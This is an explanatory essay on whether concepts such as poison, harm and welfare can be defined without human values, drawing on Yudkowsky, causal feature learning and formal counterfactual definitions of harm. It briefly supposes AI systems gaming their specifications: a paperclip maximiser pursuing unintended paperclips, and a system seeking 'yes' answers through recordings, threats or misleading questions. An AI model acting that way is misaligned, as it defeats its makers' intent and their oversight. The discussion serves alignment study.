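If the law adopted Jauhar's proposal, a poison that put people into a permanent coma could come to count as fatal because hospitals were short of kidneys, even though nothing about its victims had changed. This is a good reason to ask separately whether someone has died and whether doctors may take their organs. Whether someone has died would still depend on values. According to HCPLive (2026), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan defends the brain criterion but acknowledges that it rests on judgements that have shifted with technology since the 1960s.

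### Vodka and hormones

Yudkowsky called a category *unnatural* if the boundary people draw around it depends sensitively on the exact values in their utility function. He thought the most unnatural categories tend to be the values themselves. For instance, whether permanent electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre would be "true happiness" depends mostly on whether one thinks that kind of pleasure is worth having.

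Writers on AI alignment who call such categories *value-laden* emphasize that a learner lacks a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires and how to apply them. Suppose an AI system has to cure cancer without important side effects. One treatment raises thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably doesn't matter. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's emotional state, which most people would think matters a great deal. A system with a perfect model of the body could predict both changes and all their consequences. Someone would still have to tell it that moods matter more than hormone levels, unless it avoided or reported every side effect.

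The same paper suggests that "poison" really means something like a substance that produces low utility when given to a human. Some people regard vodka as a poison and others don't, though they may agree on what it does to the liver, how many people it kills and how much people enjoy drinking it. A learner could discover all of these facts from biological and social data and still be unable to tell which side was using the word correctly.

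This definition explains the argument about vodka but fails in simpler cases. A sugar pill that someone takes in place of a vital antibiotic can produce very low utility, but it isn't a poison. Rat poison is a poison even though it produces high utility for the householder by killing rats. According to Plato, Socrates drank hemlock calmly and did not think death was an evil, but it was still a poison for him. In these cases people classify the substance by what it does to the body, whether or not anyone welcomes the result.

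### How much a physical endpoint settles

For most fatal poisons, death in the ordinary physical sense is enough. When cyanide, carbon monoxide, hemlock or viper venom kills someone, the heart and breathing usually stop soon afterwards, and the person is dead by all three criteria in the table above. A learner that used a stopped heart as its effect variable would classify these substances correctly without knowing about the Schiavo case. Somebody has to choose death as the effect because it matters to people, but that choice takes very little information to convey, and hardly anyone would object to it.

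Death doesn't work as the test for poisons that destroy the brain and spare the heart, at least where hospitals can keep the victim's body functioning. These disputed cases were rarer before medicine could keep a body functioning after the brain was destroyed. As Yudkowsky pointed out, someone in Terry's condition would once have stopped breathing long before anyone could argue about her.

A test that only detects death also misses substances that make people ill without killing them, which include much of what people call poisonous. The test could include other effects, such as kidney failure, vomiting or a day in bed, but someone would have to decide which are bad enough to count. A parent choosing berries for a toddler might count a mild headache even if a toxicologist would not.

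The most difficult cases are those where the physical effect is the same and only its value differs. An anaesthetic puts a patient to sleep before surgery. The same dose secretly put in that person's drink would have the same effect, but the police would call it poisoning. No measurement of the body over the next hour could distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the person wanted and what the sleep was for.

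The word "poison" depends on values much more in some uses than in others. In the discussion of MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*, which reintroduced Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter called torekp objected to dividing categories into natural and unnatural, because categories can be more or less natural. If a natural category is one that every conceivable rational being would have to use, whatever its values, there are probably none. If it is one that every such being could in principle recognise, all categories are natural, because an outsider can work out what an agent finds useful from the agent and its utility function, without sharing its values.

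Yudkowsky's definition can accommodate this, since a boundary can depend on values to different degrees. We can roughly measure the dependence by how far the boundary moves when we replace one person's values with another's. For cyanide it hardly moves, for vodka it moves a good deal, and for "true happiness" it may move almost anywhere. Torekp is also right that a learner can use our values without sharing them, just as a vegetarian can predict which dishes a meat-eater will order. But torekp takes the agent's utility function as given, and nobody has written one down for human beings.

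### Giving the learner a utility function

In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, David Kinney and David Watson argue that causal feature learning gives poor results unless it also takes into account what an agent wants. Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke, and it uses invented probabilities of dying at various ages.

| Choice | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or later |
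|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brands | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The person's utilities depend on both the choice and the age at death:

| Choice | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 | 1,772 |
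| Other brands | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 | 1,729 |
| No smoking | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 1,947 |

The last column follows from the rest. The expected utility of a choice c is the utility of each outcome e, weighted by its probability when someone brings about c:

EU(c) = Σ P(e | do(c)) u(c, e)

The expected utility of not smoking is 0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.948 × 2,000 + 0.001 × 2,050, or about 1,947. Whatever age this person dies at, they would rather have smoked Marlboros, since Marlboro has the highest utility in every column. Not smoking has the highest expected utility only because it makes an early death much less likely.

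Causal feature learning puts two causes in the same class only if they give every outcome the same probability. It therefore separates Marlboro from other cigarette brands, even though the probability of any outcome differs by at most 0.004 between them and "smoker" would be a more useful category. A tolerance of 0.01 would merge the brands without using utilities, but it would also merge an anaesthetic that kills one patient in 10,000 with one that kills one in 200. How large a difference we can ignore depends on the outcome, so setting the tolerance already involves a value judgement.

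When the method also groups outcomes, it makes the opposite mistake. In every row, dying before 50 is as probable as dying at 90 or later, so the method treats them as one outcome, which no sensible person would do. This mistake should be much rarer than the other, because it depends on an odd coincidence in the invented figures, in which smokers are about 25 times as likely as non-smokers to reach 90. One might try to prevent it by merging only neighbouring outcomes, but Kinney and Watson note that people sometimes have good reasons to group opposite extremes. For example, a doctor may send patients to hospital if their temperature is either far too high or far too low.

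Kinney and Watson's alternative, *pragmatic causal feature learning*, uses two rules:

- Two causes are equivalent if both have the highest expected utility available, or if neither does.
- Two outcomes are equivalent if they have the same utility as each other whatever the cause.

Marlboro is now grouped with other cigarette brands, because none of them is the best choice. Dying before 50 is separate from dying after 90 because their utilities differ by thousands of points.

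As in the original method, the learner can save experiments by starting from existing records. It groups causes that have the same average utility in those records and tests one from each group. Kinney and Watson prove a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem for this procedure. The procedure has the same weakness as the original method with dangers that people deliberately avoid.

One simulation used 10,000 samples of a cause and an effect, each with four possible values: −2, −1, 1 and 2. The original algorithm merged the causes −1 and 1 because both gave the outcomes the same probabilities. The pragmatic algorithm merged the causes −2 and 2, which gave the outcomes different probabilities but had the same expected utility of 2.25. It kept −1 and 1 separate because their expected utilities were 4.5 and 7.5. Both algorithms therefore worked as intended, but the simulation isn't evidence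 that anyone would make better decisions with the pragmatic one.

Kinney and Watson also reanalysed 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-surface temperature records from the equatorial Pacific. The original algorithm had found four wind patterns, including one that brings the warm water of El Niño and one that brings the cold water of La Niña. Kinney and Watson gave their algorithm the preferences of an imaginary agent who wants the sea to be almost exactly 26 °C. They set it to find four clusters, but only one stood out as a distinct wind pattern, an extreme form of the one that causes El Niño. They interpret this as how an agent who dreads El Niño and is fairly indifferent to other weather would classify the winds. A fisherman with other preferences would presumably get different categories from the same records.

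One objection they raise is that the method is trivial, because an algorithm told what an agent cares about may only repeat the agent's interests and discover nothing about the world. They reply that scientific discovery always serves some goal. The smoking tables suggest a more direct answer. Marlboro has the highest utility at every age of death, so an algorithm that only repeated the agent's interests would recommend it. The algorithm needs the facts about mortality to recommend against it.

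### A deadly option and a slightly worse one

Grouping causes by whether they are optimal creates only two classes, so it ignores how much worse than the best option a cause is. Suppose we add cyanide to the smoking tables as a fourth choice, with certain death before 50 and an expected utility of −1,000. Other brands of cigarette have an expected utility of 1,729, but neither they nor cyanide are the best choice, so both fall into the same class as Marlboro.

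The classes also depend on what else is available. If we add a fifth choice, not smoking and taking a daily walk, with an expected utility of 1,950, it becomes the only optimal choice, and not smoking without the walk falls into the same class as cyanide. If only cigarettes and cyanide are available, Marlboro is the only optimal choice. These classes may be enough for a person making a single decision, who only needs to know what to choose. But a chemist who writes "poison" on a bottle doesn't know what other choices the person who picks it up will have.

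Before it reaches this grouping, Kinney and Watson's method forms a finer one by putting together causes with equal expected utility. Stopping there would keep cyanide separate from cigarettes, but it would also separate Marlboro (expected utility 1,772) from other brands (1,729), which is the fault they set out to correct. A usable concept of poison would have to ignore small differences in utility but not large ones.

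One way to compare these choices is to measure how much worse each is than a fixed alternative. Compared with not smoking, this person loses about 175 units of utility with Marlboro, 218 with other brands and 2,947 with cyanide. If a poison is anything that causes a loss of more than 1,000, only cyanide qualifies. With a limit of 100, all three do. The units are arbitrary, so neither limit means anything by itself, but the ratios are meaningful, and cyanide is about 17 times as bad for this person as Marlboro. The tables don't determine how many times worse than a cigarette something must be to count as a poison.

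The loss would also have to happen through the body's chemistry, since otherwise a heavy tax on cigarettes could make them count as poison. And the concept would have to work for people with different utility functions, because a warning label can't change with each reader. In practice, toxicologists get around most of these difficulties by choosing a few effects that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as death or organ failure, and measuring the doses that cause them. This makes the label stable but leaves out whatever people disagree about, including much of the argument over vodka.

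The baseline is harder to standardise. Not smoking was an easy baseline to choose, because a person who doesn't smoke simply goes on living. But for a patient who received a mediocre cancer drug, the baseline could be either no treatment or a better drug.

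## What must be supplied before harm can be defined formally?

A bad outcome is neither sufficient nor necessary for harm. Suppose a patient takes a mediocre cancer drug and dies of the cancer just as soon as she would have without the drug. The drug failed to help her, but it didn't harm her. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example of harm without a bad outcome, in which a thief steals half of someone's lottery winnings. The winner is still rich, but is worse off than without the theft, so the thief has done harm.

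A definition of harm must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and causally link the action to the difference. The most widely accepted definition, the *counterfactual comparative account*, does both. Under this account, an action harms a person if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off.

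### The heart attack and the cannonball

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes a counterexample from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him if he had still been alive. The account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, because he would have been dead anyway, but almost everyone would say that it did. This is an example of *pre-emption*, in which one cause does the damage before a second cause can do the same. The account also implies that a robber does not harm his victims if other robbers would otherwise have robbed them.

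Bradley concluded from such difficulties that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Both groups of researchers tried to repair it instead, using *structural causal models*. These consist of equations for how each variable depends on others, plus background circumstances that the equations don't explain. The probabilities P(E | do(x)) describe a population, but a structural causal model can also describe what would have happened to one person. To work this out, we keep that person's background circumstances the same, change the action, and calculate the new result.

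### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. Doctors prefer treatment 1, but causal feature learning would put the two treatments in the same class because recovery is equally probable under both. Kinney and Watson's pragmatic version would do the same if the patients care only about surviving.

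The reason appears once we know what would happen to each patient under every option. In the model, half of the patients are robust enough to recover unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, and these three traits are independent of each other. Out of 100 patients, that gives:

| Type of patient | Number | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
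| Robust, not allergic | 40 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Robust, allergic | 10 | Recovers | Recovers | Dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24 | Dies | Recovers | Recovers |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6 | Dies | Recovers | Dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16 | Dies | Dies | Recovers |
| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4 | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| Total who recover | | 50 | 80 | 80 |

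Twenty patients die on each treatment. All those who die on treatment 1 would have died without it, but ten of those who die on treatment 2 would have lived if untreated.

Richens and colleagues turn this difference into a number. Let a be the action someone took, y the outcome that followed, and U the utility function of the person affected. Let ā be a *default action*, the alternative with which we compare a. Leaving out facts known beforehand, such as the patient's medical history, the *counterfactual harm* of the action is

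h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here Y_ā is the outcome the same person would have had under the default action, and the sum runs over all its possible values y*. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. Benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

If recovery has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies on the treatment but would have recovered without it. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, because out of every 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would otherwise have died and treatment 2 saves 40.

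Richens and colleagues prove that an action's advantage over the default always splits in this way:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

In the example, the left side is 0.8 − 0.5 for both treatments, and the right side is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. The theorem holds because, for any one person, the amount by which they are better off minus the amount by which they are worse off equals the difference between the two utilities. Averaging this equality over everyone gives the theorem.

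So anyone who only maximises expected utility will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues represent a doctor who won't by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how strongly the doctor wants to avoid doing harm. They applied this to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on a meta-analysis of trials, with no drug as the default. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day with λ at 0 and 17.3 with λ at 100. A slightly reduced dose could remove 90% of the expected harm and lose only 2% of the average improvement. But the utility in this model was the reduction in symptoms, so a side effect that left the symptom score unchanged did not count as harm.

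Giving a learning system a fixed extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would avoid all this, but only until the facts change. Suppose new formulations reverse the two drugs, so that treatment 1 now kills people with an allergy and treatment 2 merely fails in some patients. The recovery rates are still 80%, but the penalty now makes the system favour the drug that kills. Richens and colleagues prove that, if the person's utility depends to some extent on the outcome, any objective based only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome will favour needless harm after some change in how outcomes follow from actions, even if the system trains again after the change. They don't show that such changes are common.

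A system that reliably avoids harm therefore needs a causal model, and a clinical trial can't fully supply one. Trials of these drugs would find recovery rates of 50%, 80% and 80%, but they couldn't show how many of the people who died on treatment 2 would have lived without it, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a level of utility instead of a default action. Their *causal utility model* adds three things to a structural causal model: an outcome variable O, which bundles together everything that matters to the person; a utility function u, with values from 0 to 1; and a *default utility* d. An event X = x with outcome o harms the person if it meets two conditions:

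- The outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- There is an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here, taken from Halpern's earlier work. Roughly, x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if replacing x with x′ would have led to o′, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values.

Holding variables fixed solves the problem of the cannonball, which would have killed Batman if the heart attack had not. In the model, Batman dies if his heart stops or if the cannonball kills him, and the cannonball kills him only if it hits him while his heart is beating. He was already dead when it hit him, so the variable "killed by the cannonball" had the value "no". If we remove the heart attack and let the other variables change as a result, that value becomes "yes" and Batman still dies. If we remove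 the heart attack but keep the value at "no", he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default utility is that of being alive, the utility of his death is lower, so both conditions hold and the heart attack harmed him.

In a more practical case, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It will hit the other car within 8 seconds, but its makers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to the collision. If the default utility is 1, steering into the fence harmed Bob, because he would have been unhurt without it, holding fixed the fact that he didn't hit the other car.

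That seems harsh on the manufacturer, so Beckers and colleagues add a stronger notion, *strict harm*, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. Doing nothing would have given Bob 0 instead of 0.5, so the harm wasn't strict. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved round the obstacle. If he is right about his driving and we add "alert Bob" to the list of possible actions, the harm becomes strict. The verdict depends on which alternatives the model includes, just as adding a daily walk changed which choices counted as optimal for the smoker.

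### Where the two definitions disagree

In the table of patients, sixteen in a hundred die on treatment 1 but would have recovered on treatment 2. With no treatment as the default action, Richens and colleagues find that treatment 1 did not harm them. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, it harmed all sixteen if treatment 2 was a possible action and recovery is the default. Richens and colleagues object that doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for these patients, not harmful. People usually discuss the risks of a medicine this way, but Richens and colleagues grant that comparing treatment 1 with treatment 2 may suit a doctor who could tell in advance which treatment each patient needed.

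Beckers and colleagues object to defining harm by comparison with a default action. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient. But the obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which is what the doctor did, so the comparison shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and needn't be the morally right action. Comparing the drug with no treatment does show the harm, but this works only because someone knew to choose a different default.

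They also disagree about pre-emption. Richens and colleagues let users of their definition ignore some of the routes by which an action affects a person. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, we can measure the direct harm of Alice's theft by ignoring its effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that the definition doesn't determine which routes to ignore, so users can adjust the result to suit themselves.

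Richens and colleagues defend this freedom with two stories. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Both stories have the same equations and three outcomes ranked from best to worst, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore count the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting. If the default is the best of the three outcomes, the definition of Beckers and colleagues gives "harm, but not strict harm" in both stories. A formula that uses only the equations and the utilities can't distinguish the two stories, so anyone who wants different verdicts has to supply something more.

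The automatic search for variables to hold fixed can also go wrong. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer and two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harm. Yet the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. With a lower default utility, the officer's inaction would no longer count as harm, but neither would the second sharpshooter's shot.

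### The inputs and the baseline

Neither definition can give a verdict until someone has supplied the following:

| Input | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose utility | The affected person's | Usually the affected person's, but possibly someone else's |
| Which outcomes | Whatever the action can influence and the utility function covers | One variable that combines everything relevant |
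| Baseline | A default action or policy | A default utility |
| Alternatives | The default action only | Every alternative in the model |
| Causal knowledge | A causal model and, if needed, a choice of routes | A causal model with separate variables for competing causes |

Even the first row can be controversial. Beckers and colleagues suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, we might use the parent's view of what is good for the child.

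Changing only the baseline can reverse a verdict. Suppose a patient with the disease receives no treatment and dies. If the person who failed to treat them was a passing stranger with no duty of care, Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default, and the harm is zero. If it was a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. The table then gives an expected harm of 0.3, because 30 in 100 untreated patients die who would have recovered on treatment 1. The two omissions have the same physical effects, so the difference in harm comes entirely from what we expected each person to do.

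The choice of default utility can also change whether an act counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues judge that a diner who decides not to tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The default differs between the two places, though the waiter may have the same preferences and lose the same sum in both.

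Neither Richens and colleagues nor Beckers and colleagues offer a general rule for choosing the baseline, and both groups regard this flexibility as an advantage. Richens and colleagues compare it to asking whether a treatment is effective, which we can't answer until we know whether the alternative is a placebo or another drug. The comparison is fair, but researchers state the alternative when they publish a trial, whereas people arguing about harm often don't notice that they have different baselines in mind. To apply either group's definition, they would at least have to state one. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising them may be using different baselines.

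### Harm when the causal model is unknown

Observers usually cannot read the causal model that guides an AI system's decisions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from only a system's decisions and their results about the harm it expects to cause. They assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about how often each result follows each decision are correct. They also assume that each person's utility is either 0 or 1 and that the observer can record it.

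With the two treatments, an observer would see that 20% of patients die on either drug and 50% die without one. Perhaps none of the people who die on the drug would have recovered untreated, or perhaps all of them would. The expected harm must therefore lie between 0 and 0.2. More generally, if r is the proportion of good outcomes under the decision and r₀ the proportion under the default,

max{0, r₀ − r} ≤ expected harm ≤ min{r₀, 1 − r}

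These are the standard limits for the probability that someone does badly under the decision and would have done well under the default, which is how Bellot and colleagues define harm in their proof. The formula printed in their theorem instead gives a range from 0.3 to 0.5 for the two treatments, which excludes the true values of 0 and 0.1. This looks like a slip, because the printed limits are correct for a different quantity, the probability of doing well under both options.

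The corrected limits can be informative. If 99% of patients recovered on a drug, the expected harm could be at most 0.01, whatever the system's internal model. If only 30% recovered, against 50% without the drug, the expected harm would be at least 0.2. But the range is the same for treatments 1 and 2. A system's internal model could imply that treatment 2 kills no one who would otherwise have lived, or that it kills one such patient in five, and the system could make the same decisions with the same results. Observing it for longer wouldn't reveal which model it used. The observer also has to choose the default and decide what counts as a good outcome before calculating anything.

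### Where the utilities come from

Both definitions work with any utility function. By either definition, the imaginary drug that leaves people contented but unable to follow a conversation does no harm if the function measures pleasure, but a great deal if it measures knowledge and friendship.

The definitions therefore derive harm from welfare and a baseline, without defining welfare itself. They are still useful because they separate disagreements about causes and comparisons from disagreements about what makes a life go well. A system that had to avoid harm would need a utility function that gave the right numbers to harms such as burns, broken promises and thefts from lottery winners, rather than a list of them. Neither group of researchers explains how to get such a function.

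## Is it circular to define these concepts by human welfare?

A system with a utility function that measured welfare could use it to define harm, and then use harm to define much of what people mean by poison and safety. Critics can object that this plan is trivial, because "poison kills" is uninformative if "poison" just means "what kills". They can also object that it is circular, because people explain welfare in terms of health, injury and flourishing, which are themselves defined by their effects on people. A third objection is that it leads to an infinite regress, because a system that asks a person what counts as harm must first know what counts as asking.

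### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to cause sleep, and they applaud him. "Hemlock killed him because it is a poison" seems to explain just as little. If a poison is defined as something that kills, then "poisons kill" can't be false, and no experiment could test it.

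But "hemlock is a poison" could have been false, and someone had to find out that it was true. The definition also leaves open how hemlock kills. In the imaginary trial of six substances, the researchers fixed the meaning of "fatal poison" before they gave anyone a dose, but still needed the trial to learn that carbon monoxide was one and ethanol wasn't. The candidate's mistake was to offer his answer as the mechanism, but even that answer has some content. It attributes the sleep to the opium instead of the late hour or the patient's expectations, and a placebo trial could show that to be wrong.

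Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, faces the same difficulty with the idea of what is good for a person. He grants that an explanation that follows directly from a definition is unimpressive unless the concept can also explain other things. For example, he uses the concept to explain why only one of two dehydrated travellers feels better after drinking what he wants. Lonnie drinks milk and Tad drinks clear liquids, and Tad feels better because his wants better match what is good for him. We can't replace "what is good for him" with "what he thinks is good for him" in this explanation, because Lonnie could have been just as convinced about the milk.

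Railton also argues that we can still use a concept to explain things after reducing it to something more basic. Physicists can explain valence, an atom's capacity to combine with others, by the atom's structure, but chemists still use valence to explain which compounds form. Similarly, a toxicologist who knows exactly how cyanide and hemlock kill still needs the concept of poison to explain why parents keep both away from children.

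The charge of triviality contains a warning for anyone building a system that learns such concepts. If the system labels a substance poisonous only after someone has died from it, the label can't help predict that death. The concept becomes useful when the system can apply it based on other evidence, such as the substance's structure or its effect on cells in a dish, and use it to predict deaths. Whether good enough evidence exists is an empirical question about chemistry and the body.

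### A circle of definitions

Suppose a system looks up the meaning of each word in turn. A poison is a substance that kills people or makes them ill. An illness is a bodily condition that is bad for the person who has it, and something is bad for a person if it lowers their welfare. A natural definition of welfare includes health, freedom from injury and a flourishing life, but health is largely the absence of illness, so the definitions form a loop. Dictionaries are full of such loops, which cause little trouble because readers already know some of the words.

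A system without the concepts of welfare, harm, benefit and poison would learn from their definitions only how the words relate to each other. Suppose a function U measures welfare, harm is a fall in U below some baseline, benefit is a rise above it, and a poison is a substance that does harm through the body's chemistry. If we replace U with −U throughout, all the definitions still hold, but harms and benefits change places, so cyanide counts as beneficial and its antidote as a poison. The definitions are circular but consistent. Like the equations x = 2y and y = x/2, they have too many solutions to settle what the words mean.

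Adding y = 3 to those equations fixes both unknowns. In the same way, information about welfare from outside the circle can break it, so the circle is vicious only if the learner gets nothing but definitions. That information could be a set of examples, a record of what people choose, or a measurement that tends to go with doing well. But welfare has a separate value for every outcome that people care about, so a single fact determines much less here than in algebra. Knowing that death is usually worse than a headache rules out −U but leaves countless other candidates.

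Reducing many concepts to one is still useful. Suppose a teacher gives a system verdicts on 1,000 outcomes for each of 50 concepts, such as poison, injury and unsafe toy. That takes 50,000 verdicts. If each concept is instead a rule about welfare with its own baseline, threshold and causal route, the teacher needs only 1,000 welfare values and 150 settings, three for each concept, provided that the system can work out what causes what. The system can also use evidence about one concept for another. For example, what it learns from burns about how bad pain is also applies to the side effects of drugs.

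Mistakes about welfare carry over to the other concepts too. If the teacher sets the value of companionship too low, the system will be too lenient about both solitary confinement and drugs that make people withdrawn. A separate mistake about poisons would not have affected the other concepts. A shared mistake is easier to notice, though, because it shows up in many places. The reduction also fits harm better than poison, since hemlock was a poison for Socrates regardless of what he thought about dying.

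### Asking a person

A system could avoid the circle by asking people what counts as welfare instead of using a definition, but their answers may not cover cases they never imagined. Yudkowsky discussed this approach in 2008, using paperclips as his example. In ordinary life, anything that holds papers together will do as a paperclip. That test isn't enough for a machine whose makers want paperclips for their own sake, because it then matters exactly which objects count. The makers show the machine paperclips and near misses such as staples, and it learns to sort them correctly. Later, the machine fills the universe with paperclips the size of molecules, which its makers would have rejected after some thought but had never imagined.

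Yudkowsky imagines a reader who proposes that the machine ask him whether something is a paperclip and see if he says "Yes". Yudkowsky replies only with a hint, the words "Ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'".

A recording of the reader's voice can also produce a "Yes", and the reader himself might say it in response to a misleading question or a threat. The definition of "me" has to distinguish him from any copies of him, and settle whether he is still the right person to ask after a drug has left him contented but unable to follow a conversation. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter suggested modelling his brain molecule by molecule and using the model to work out what was right. Another imagined identifying himself to a system by his DNA, brain scans and records of his life. In this scenario, the system then meets an alien intelligence that simulates vast numbers of beings who fit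 the description and desperately want pebbles sorted into correct heaps, and the system joins in the sorting.

Filling some of these gaps makes the definition circular again. To exclude threats and misleading questions, we have to say which ways of influencing an answer are acceptable. The obvious rule is that they mustn't damage the person's judgement, but damaging someone's judgement is a kind of harm.

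But instructions to people have the same structure. Any explanation of "ask" will use other words that might need explaining, but people soon reach words they all react to the same way. Whether the regress is vicious for a machine depends on what the machine can do and what it is trying to achieve. If a program sends a toxicologist a list of 500 substances to label, everyone can agree on when she has answered, and the program cannot change her mind. But for a system that chooses its actions to get yeses, any event that wrongly counts as a yes is a possible shortcut, and a more capable system can bring about more such events. As another commenter noted, people can replace a descriptive category when circumstances change, but a category that serves as a goal has to be right in every borderline case, including cases that have never come up.

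Asking also works only if the person knows the answer. Lonnie would have said yes to the milk.

### Can a value term be invisible from outside?

Examples can break the circle only if a learner can generalize from them to new cases. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that this may be impossible with value terms if the learner looks only at neutral descriptions of the cases. He accepted that values *supervene* on other facts, so that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. Supervenience guarantees that a complete list of cruel acts could exist, but the acts on it might share no feature that someone who doesn't understand cruelty could recognize. Philosophers call this idea *shapelessness*.

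In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes examples from other philosophers. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but causing pain during a spinal tap is not. Refusing chocolate to a child who desperately wants it might be cruel, or it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. Sharing the chocolate might be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. We could seemingly keep adding such qualifications indefinitely.

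Fatal poisons at least share a result, the victim's death. If McDowell's point applies to harm, a complete list of the consequences of a burn and a broken promise might show nothing in common between them unless it described some of those consequences as bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out McDowell's argument that we can't split a value term into a neutral description that fits exactly the right cases and an attitude towards those cases. If we could, someone could learn which cases the term covers without understanding the attitude, which McDowell thinks is impossible. In the entry's example, someone who couldn't even imagine holding the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" would have trouble predicting what its users would call lewd. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that McDowell's remarks concern evaluation in general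 and not only richly descriptive words such as "tactful". If so, they also apply to "harm" and "good for someone".

How much shapelessness would hinder a learner depends on how strong the claim is. In its weaker form, the neutral description isn't part of the word's meaning, so competent speakers couldn't state it. People used the word "water" long before anyone discovered that water is H₂O, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a value term might likewise match a neutral description that only investigation could reveal. A learner with enough data might find that description, and would be stuck only if no such description existed.

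Even then, McDowell's argument would apply only to an outsider who can't engage with the values behind the word. A system can use people's values without sharing them, but it would need data about the people as well as the acts.

### Patterns, jade and horses

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected to shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that neutral information readily changes our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that she did wrong. We change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change them back if we then learn that many more people died as a result.

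Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains the main argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People learn a word from a finite number of cases, yet after enough examples of games they can usually say whether a new activity is a game. The three philosophers argue that the best explanation is that games have something in common, however complicated, which people pick up from the examples. The common element may contain an "or". Some games might have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, so that every game has F1 or F2 or F3. The same should be true of wrong acts.

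A learner needs a pattern to judge kinds of act it hasn't seen. Ten yes-or-no features can describe 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of act. If the harmful kinds followed no pattern in those features, a learner given verdicts on 500 kinds could only guess at the other 524. So a learner that consistently does much better than chance on new kinds has found a pattern, even if no one can put it into words.

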